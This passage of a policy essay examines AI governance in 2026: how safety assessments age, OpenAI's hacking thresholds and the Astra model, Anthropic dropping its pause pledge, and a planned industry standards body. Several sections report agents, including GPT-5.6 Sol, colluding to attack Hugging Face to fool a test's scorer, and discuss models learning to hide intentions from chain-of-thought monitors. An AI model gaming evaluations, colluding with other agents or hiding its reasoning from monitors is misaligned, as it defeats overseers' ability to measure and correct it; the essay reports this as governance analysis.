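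Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The UN panel has the better claim to speak for the world, but the *International AI Safety Report* is more useful to specialists. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also co-chairs the panel, so agreement between the two is not fully independent.

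### Papers by company and university researchers

Researchers from companies, universities and government institutes can also write an account together. In July 2025, about 40 of them published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, respectively, before moving to OpenAI.

Many models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or another model can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. "Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" argues that this check is valuable but could easily be lost. For instance, if developers punish a model in training for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. The paper recommends that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is and publish the results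 in system cards.

A year later, METR and Redwood also relied on agents' written reasoning to work out that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. The paper was useful because people who train models had helped to write it, and because its recommendation was one a developer could act on soon. But its authors spoke only for themselves and could not commit their employers to anything.

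Collaboration between leading AI companies and universities seems to be unusual. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly few papers with authors from both the leading companies and the leading universities it studied.

### Why academic accounts become abstract

Academic research is abstract for several reasons, and lack of access is probably the most important. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. The companies focused on training models to behave well and testing them, mostly before release.

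Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers on these subjects made up only 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The companies have records of how people use their products but little reason to publish bad news about them. University researchers are freer to publish, but they must rely on incidents reported in the press and a few sets of conversations that are old or heavily summarised. A professor who wants to study how chatbots persuade people may therefore end up writing about persuasion in general.

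Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, so their figures undercount what companies disclose, and a search for keywords in titles and abstracts will miss some papers. They also see the companies' focus on models before release as a distraction from harm to actual users, a criticism that looks weaker since an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face. But they are right that outsiders need data. They propose giving approved academics limited samples of companies' records, auditors more, and regulators the most.

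Broad categories are a second cause of vagueness. "Loss of control" can cover both a rogue superintelligence and an agent that ignores an instruction, so a statement that is true of both has to leave out most of the detail. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by reserving the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. But this definition excludes the Hugging Face attack, and would exclude most of the incidents that engineers have to deal with.

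Academic careers also reward novelty. A researcher who names a new kind of failure can expect more citations than one who repeats an existing test on newer models, even though a regulator may need the repeated test more. James Diggans wanted someone to repeat the DNA screening exercise every six months, but few universities would promote a scientist for doing so.

### How old the evidence is when it arrives

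Slow publication is the easiest cause to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of larger study that the *International AI Safety Report* had called for. The Report also mentions an unreported study, which is probably this one, since the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund both.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions turned off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

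Three of the tasks formed the core of the procedure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the steps, but AI often gave them wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

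The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people finished that the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

By the time anyone could read this, the models were no longer new:

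| Date | Event | Age of Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 | New |
| 26 June 2025 | The trial begins | 1 month |
| 22 August 2025 | The trial ends | 3 months |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish | 9 months |
| February 2027 | The next full *International AI Safety Report*, if it appears a year after the last | 21 months |

The trial came too late for the 2026 edition, which covered only evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own has doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in 21 months. Those tasks are not laboratory work, so the trend doesn't show that AI will become eight times as helpful to a novice biologist. But an official who reads about the trial in 2027 will learn very little about the models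 on sale then.

Brief updates between editions of the Report are meant to shorten the wait. Two were published in 2025, the second on 25 November, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). An update can shorten the time between a study's publication and its use, but not the six months Hong and colleagues needed to analyse and write up their results.

### What slow research is good for

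The same trial is also the best argument for slow research. A company can run a biology quiz on a new model in an afternoon, but the result does not show what a person can do with the model's answers. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. The trial showed that both figures were far too high, which no quiz would have revealed.

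This result is also compatible with Anthropic's, because AI can help people write a much better plan without helping them much with the lab work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that newer models could do. But quiz scores may overstate how much help a novice gets, and that could well remain true for several generations of models.

General concepts last longer still. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described models that find loopholes in their tests, and warned that groups of agents might collude, although there was little evidence of this yet. Five months later, hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face in an attempt to fool a test's scorer. The warning was too general to prevent the attack, but it gave investigators some of the vocabulary to describe it.

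The more specific concepts could even have helped the on-call staff at OpenAI. To judge how dangerous a model's surroundings are, the Report suggests looking at how important the surrounding systems are, what the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. An engineer who had asked on 27 June what the agents could reach might have stopped the test. The trouble with academic work is that it often stops before anyone has turned its general ideas into a question for the person on duty.

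### What makes an assessment usable

An assessment is most useful if each important finding names a capability, a test, a level of confidence and an expiry date. An entry for the laboratory trial might look like this:

- Capability: helping people with almost no laboratory experience to carry out the steps needed to make a virus.
- Test: a randomised trial with 153 people over eight weeks, using models from mid-2025 without safety filters.
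- Confidence: moderate that AI did not make success on a typical task more than about 2.6 times as likely, and low on whether it helped at all.
- Expiry: 22 August 2026, a year after the trial ended, or earlier if a new model does much better on the relevant biology tests.

Naming the capability tells a legislator what a rule would cover, and describing the test lets other researchers repeat it. Stating the confidence level keeps readers from mistaking a weak result for proof of safety, as they easily could if a newspaper reported only the 5.2% and the 6.6%. All of this would fit in a short table at the end of a chapter, which the writers could update without rewriting the chapter.

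The entry has an expiry date because a finding about what AI models can do may be out of date before the next edition. Scientific reports do not normally carry one, since a finding about the climate or a disease usually stays true for years. After the entry expires, officials should read it as a record of what older models could do, and treat the effect of current models as unknown until somebody repeats the test.

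## Agreeing on thresholds and red lines

A scientific assessment can show how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory, but somebody has to decide how much help is too much and what must happen when a model reaches that level. A threshold triggers a safeguard or restriction, while a red line prohibits a behaviour or use. The EU's AI Act sets a few red lines, such as its ban on certain kinds of social scoring. Most limits on frontier models are thresholds, and the companies that train the models wrote most of them.

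### How a finding becomes a limit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of capability it tracks. The company first applied the High level for hacking in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Together, the two documents show what a developer has to settle before a finding can limit anything:

1. Threat model. How would the harm happen? OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had done severe harm. It concluded that the attackers had needed to discover advanced flaws, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery.
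2. Capability. What would a model have to be able to do? It would have to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.
3. Indicator. What can staff measure? OpenAI uses professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on simulated networks, and a set of real flaws in web applications that the model must find and exploit.
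4. Threshold. What score counts? OpenAI sets a pass mark on each test. The tests are easier than real attacks, so a model that passes all of them may have High capability but does not certainly have it.
5. Response. What must the company then do? It must apply strict security controls during development and add safeguards against misuse before release.
6. Decision. Who says that a model has crossed the threshold? OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders, makes a recommendation. Top management can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

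A developer that leaves out one of these steps has a principle instead of a rule. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation among the serious risks but sets no levels for it. The company thinks that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but an employee who fears that a new model is too persuasive has no score to cite as evidence. If there were a score but no required response, the employee could show that the model was too persuasive and the company could still release it.

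The steps can also be present but poorly connected. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The top level for hacking has almost the same wording in both documents, though one would expect a company that worries about much smaller disasters to worry about weaker models too.

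### OpenAI's hacking thresholds in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, on 5 February. The company treated the model's hacking capability as High because it had passed all the tests, though there was no definitive evidence that it was High. The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. An attack counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the score doesn't measure how reliably it performs.

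The other results changed much less. The new model did no better than its predecessor on the hacking puzzles, and it scored 90% on the web applications, against 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and the web test is meant to measure consistency. If that test decided the rating, the pass mark lay between the two scores, which differ by about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI may have given more weight to the simulated networks, but it explained its decision by giving the scores without the pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

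In an outside test by Irregular, the model could not complete a single scenario in a benchmark of long attacks under realistic constraints, which gave reason to doubt that it was really High. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High rating a conservative posture. Sam Altman was less careful, writing on X that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026), so anyone who read only his post would have thought OpenAI had proof.

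The High rating changed how people could use the model. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, and its *Cyber Safety* explains that monitors sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Customers who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity. Because OpenAI had spent months preparing these safeguards, it could announce the rating and release the model on the same day.

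Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

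OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If a monitor found a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the activity. In the 20 September incident, a training run continued for two and a half hours after a staff member had acknowledged the alert, so the 30-minute rule either did not apply to that alert or did not work.

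The *Preparedness Framework* is much blunter about a Critical model. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. It could argue that it had by then specified the necessary safeguards, and the new controls were expensive. But it wrote them in a few weeks while a valuable model depended on them, and it decided for itself that they were good enough.

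It is also unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, and held back its largest training run until 28 August partly because of the attack and Astra.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra Critical. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of the operating system starting from an ordinary user's rights.

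This is strong evidence of a dangerous skill, but it is less clear that it meets the threshold as written. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI has not explained how many would be enough. It may have further evidence, and it was right to err on the side of caution, but a company in a hurry could use the same vague word to justify being less cautious. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already called the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also warned that AI might help human hackers enormously before it could automate their work, a danger that a threshold based on automation would miss.

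Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI limited who could use Astra's most advanced hacking skills. A small group of testers got access first, with wider access for defenders planned later. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on the model's refusals and on monitors that could stop a task. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors would have had to catch the rest, about one request in 12.

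OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, two days after declaring the model Critical. On 5 November, it gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped write working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. For hacking, OpenAI therefore treated Critical as a level at which it set itself stricter requirements before going ahead, rather than as a red line.

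Outsiders could advise OpenAI at several points, but OpenAI did not need their approval for a rating or a release. Irregular and Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and in August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra. The public had 27 days between the first warning and the first release, but no formal way to object.

The thresholds also missed the most serious incident of the year. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, was rated only High, and Astra was not involved. A willingness to break rules and an insecure sandbox made the attack possible. OpenAI has since added requirements that do not depend on a hacking score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a large training run is safe before continuing it. By November, a model needed a safety review before moving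 from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Three limits on biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all worry that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and the thresholds Anthropic adopted in 2026.

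| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Cause additional harm in chosen reference scenarios |
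| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Potentially catastrophic | Severe |
| Higher level | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can produce a biological threat without human help | Expert teams can make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as Covid-19 | None for this risk |

Suppose a model can teach a chemistry graduate to make a known nerve agent but not to spread it. The model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that the person can create the threat, but perhaps not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm to expect, so its answer would depend on both how many people might try and what the model could teach them.

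The comparison also needs a baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date prevents the threshold from drifting upwards, since a new model might always look harmless compared with last year's. But it also makes the threshold harder to test. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the group without AI could use the internet of 2025, including everything added since 2021. A trial like that might show no benefit from AI even if the model had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

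Each definition is defensible, but a regulator who hears that one company's model has crossed its threshold, and that a rival's has not, still cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

A threshold limits risk only if the company is willing to act on it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on risk.

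Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company paused, its competitors would continue, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could become less safe. The company also argued that the science of testing was too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

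Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but worrying. He told Time magazine that without a clear tripwire, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another, simpler objection is that companies are most tempted to cut corners when a competitor is close behind, which is when Anthropic's promise no longer applies.

Anthropic has a good argument for common rules but a weaker one for relaxing its own. It could have kept the pledge and named the conditions under which outsiders might release the company from it. Later in 2026, Anthropic still put off the initial training of new models by six weeks, and said that this had nothing to do with any security incident. But nobody could have held it to that delay in advance, as they could have with a delay required by the pledge.

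OpenAI already had its own exception, under which it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Those conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

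### What joint efforts have contributed

The companies set their thresholds partly to meet commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where the 16 signatories promised to state the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to take advice from their home governments where appropriate.

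This produced a good number of published frameworks, an improvement on having none. But each company still chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for changing them. Anthropic had signed, and the 2026 revision of its framework is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control.

The Frontier Model Forum published an issue brief on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Such a brief can help members use terms consistently, but it does not oblige them to adopt the same limits. Three of the Forum's founders still have different thresholds for biological risk.

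The EU's code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, make the tiers measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The companies still write the tiers, but they know that the European Commission may question them. A tier above the model's present level is useful because the company has to describe the next danger before it has a product that would be affected.

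Chinese organisations have written similar documents. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, requires developers to test for extreme risks before release. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks that no developer should accept. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, governments in very different political systems now worry about the same four dangers that the EU's code covers. That is encouraging, though agreeing that biological weapons are dangerous is much easier than agreeing on what result a model must achieve to pass a safety test.

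At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed five red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another was that no AI system should autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

The Hugging Face attack shows that even a red line as clear as that one still needs much work. The agents acted on their own, but the financial harm was limited. Whether they crossed the line depends on what counts as serious, and the statement doesn't give a figure or specify who decides. California's lawmakers did set figures, but so high that the attack fell far below them.

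The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, leaves the exact lines to governments but asks them to agree on some, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. They are unlikely to meet that deadline. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes that world leaders will ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

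### Limits that are easy to measure

One way around disagreements over dangerous capabilities is to limit something everybody can measure. Several governments use the amount of computation in a model's training. South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with about 10²⁶ operations, and a draft bill in the US Congress would use a comparable figure, according to GCSP. A developer knows this number before it finishes training, and two honest inspectors should get roughly the same answer.

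But the amount of computation used to train a model is a weak indicator of what the model can do. Training methods improve, so a later model may learn the same dangerous skill as an earlier one with much less computation. A computation threshold is therefore useful for deciding which models require testing, but much less useful for deciding which are safe.

In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI suggested a different yardstick. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. Whenever a model was about to pass a limit, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They would base the limits largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

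perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and it is as uncertain as somebody guessing the roll of an eight-sided die. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths, and it is easier to guess the next letter than the next word. Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can check them.

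Even a perfect version would not identify specific threats. A regulator would know that a model's perplexity had fallen from 8 to 7, but not whether the model had become better at writing poetry or malware. Partly for this reason, OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests. It also proposes that the safeguards at the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which is sensible because monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

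### The Dumfries House Principles

Three days after that report, King Charles III hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles on AI. The principles came out of a meeting he held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, government, universities and charities took part.

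Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten Dumfries House Principles. One is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and another is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The Ditchley Foundation says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices.

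Calls for prudence are far from being rules, though it would be unfair to criticise them for that. Almost every developer could claim to have been prudent in 2026. OpenAI restarted its hacking test on 7 July after taking a compromised server offline, and its staff presumably thought this was prudent enough. To make prudence a rule, somebody would have to name the capability that requires it, choose a test and a score, and say what the developer must stop doing.

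Some of the detail beneath the principles is more promising, including the idea that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about matters such as health, justice and education. This identifies who has a right and what they can demand, so a legislature would mainly have to decide which decisions count and what happens to an organisation that refuses. By contrast, the statement quoted in The National that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" leaves a court to work out nearly everything.

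The principles may still be worth having. In Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, says he appreciates that they look beyond regulation to questions about values. Critics can also cite them against a company that ignores them. But no one monitors whether companies comply, and those that don't face no penalty. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that the King called for people to put the principles into practice and said they were not the final word.

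### Who should draw the line

Developers have the best case for choosing the tests because they know their models and can act quickly. OpenAI went from new results on Astra to a public warning within days, which no legislature could have done. But developers also have a conflict of interest. A company that sets the threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it and approves its own safeguards can dismiss an expensive problem at any of those steps. It can do so without being dishonest, because the evidence is often uncertain enough to support the convenient answer.

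A joint body could keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. OpenAI argues that common standards would let developers keep improving their models without being penalized for taking more precautions. They would also let outsiders compare models directly. But members might agree only on a threshold that the least careful of them can accept. Competitors who agree on when to release products also need to be wary of competition law.

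Only a state can force a company to comply, and it has a better claim than any company to decide how much risk the public should bear. Altman and Brockman themselves write that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies cannot carry on as though the decision were theirs alone. But states are slow, many have no experts who could test a frontier model, and a legislature can choose a bad threshold as easily as a company can. Washington's voluntary scheme offers the government up to 30 days with a model before release but no power to block the release.

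These arguments apply to different steps, so one institution does not have to handle every step. Elected governments should decide how many deaths or how much damage a society will risk, and what a company must do when a model becomes too dangerous, because these are political questions. A joint body could pool the technical knowledge needed to choose and update the tests. The developer can run the tests, as long as somebody else can repeat them and has the final say on the result.

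### Fixed and revisable limits

The best argument for a fixed limit is that a company cannot move it when it becomes inconvenient, since a limit that lasts only until then gives the public very little protection. Anthropic's pledge to pause would have been easy to keep in 2023, when its models were far from dangerous. Anthropic changed the pledge after its models improved and it became harder to keep.

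However, tests become less useful as models improve. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. A law that set a pass mark on ExploitBench would have been out of date within a year or so. Limits can also prove too strict. If developers learn to control powerful models reliably, a cap chosen in 2026 might needlessly deny people better medicines.

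Staff should be able to replace a test that is no longer useful quickly, as long as they publish how the old and new scores compare, but the level of harm that a threshold is meant to prevent should change rarely and in public. Developers should be free to tighten a limit at once, but should need outside agreement to loosen it. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have restricted work on Astra overnight on 7 August, but it would have needed someone outside the company to agree that the new safeguards were sufficient before it released the model on 3 September.

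## Who should run the shared body, and how to guard against capture

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards for the most capable models. It could stop each developer from choosing its own tests, but the three companies would be setting up the organisation that judges their products.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

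The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind when he published it on 14 July 2026, the day Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) appeared. He gave up that role in August and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that the United States set up a standards body, which would work as follows:

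1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores highly enough counts as frontier-class, whatever country it comes from and whether or not people can download it. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer shares a frontier-class model up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test the model for dangerous skills, such as hacking, and for signs of deception.
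4. Staff update the tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually write secret ones that developers cannot train for.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent members would have a majority, and that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. It points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. The tests are tied to a release, so like other such checks, they would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

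Hassabis wanted the government to oversee the body, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now going ahead without it. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of what unnamed sources told The Information, reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, though both accounts may well describe the same events. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

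OpenAI has publicly confirmed only the outline. On 15 September, it said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name, the launch date of late 2026 or early 2027 and the list of possible leaders all come from unnamed sources. So do the body's planned functions:

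- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out promises they have already made
- accrediting auditors

The rules on incidents could be the most useful of these, because each developer still largely decides what to tell the others. Accreditation is riskier, since companies that control it could drop an auditor who was too strict. Beth Barnes, one of the possible scientific advisers, knows the subject as well as anyone, but she heads METR, which the organisation might have to accredit.

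The candidates for chief executive or chair include Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have approached both. According to 李's summary, the companies had not yet formally approached everyone on the list.

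The working group has not yet decided who can join or whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources. The sources do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later. As of early December, the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a leader or any enforcement powers.

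### FINRA and the nuclear industry's inspectors

The companies say their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. It is private and its members pay for it, but its power comes from the law. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion normally puts the firm out of business.

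The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA closely, approving most of its rule changes and hearing appeals against its penalties. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI authority without government backing would find it even harder to shut a company out of the market.

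State supervision did not always keep brokers' self-regulation honest. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to police these dealers, but in 1996 the SEC censured it and found that the dealers had too much influence over it. Christie and Schultz could detect the pattern because they had price records. In AI, the equivalent records are mostly logs that only the developers hold.

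Another model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, regularly inspect each plant and rate it. INPO cannot fine anyone, and it keeps its ratings confidential. But it shows chief executives how their plants compare with their peers', and a bad rating can raise insurance premiums.

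| | FINRA | INPO | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| State supervision | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | A separate state regulator inspects the same plants | None, according to The Information's sources |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, but every US nuclear operator belongs | Undecided |
| Power to punish | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Peer pressure and dearer insurance | Not announced |

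AI developers could copy INPO's methods more easily than the conditions it works under. Nuclear companies have a strong reason to correct one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. AI developers have a similar reason, but they also compete much harder for customers. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut plants down. INPO spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In 1987, the Commission shut the plant down because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

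No US agency inspects AI developers in that way, so the planned Authority would start without FINRA's legal powers or a strong regulator to act when persuasion fails.

### Letting the industry run it

An industry body would have the developers' knowledge and speed, and could pay salaries that few governments can match. It could also set standards without waiting for Congress, and a modest standard this winter might prevent more harm than an excellent law in 2029.

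Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that company heads Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and a body that certifies compliance and can limit access to dangerous systems. Without such a body, officials worried about hacking were improvising in summer 2026. They had intervened twice at short notice, first over Anthropic's models and then over GPT-5.6.

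The body would have difficulty ruling against a founder. Suppose its tests show that OpenAI should delay a model worth billions of dollars. OpenAI could accept the delay, argue for an easier test or leave, and the last two would cost it much less. Self-regulation can still work if leaving is also expensive, as it is for a broker. According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding another organisation, which may not solve anything.

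### Giving the job to the state

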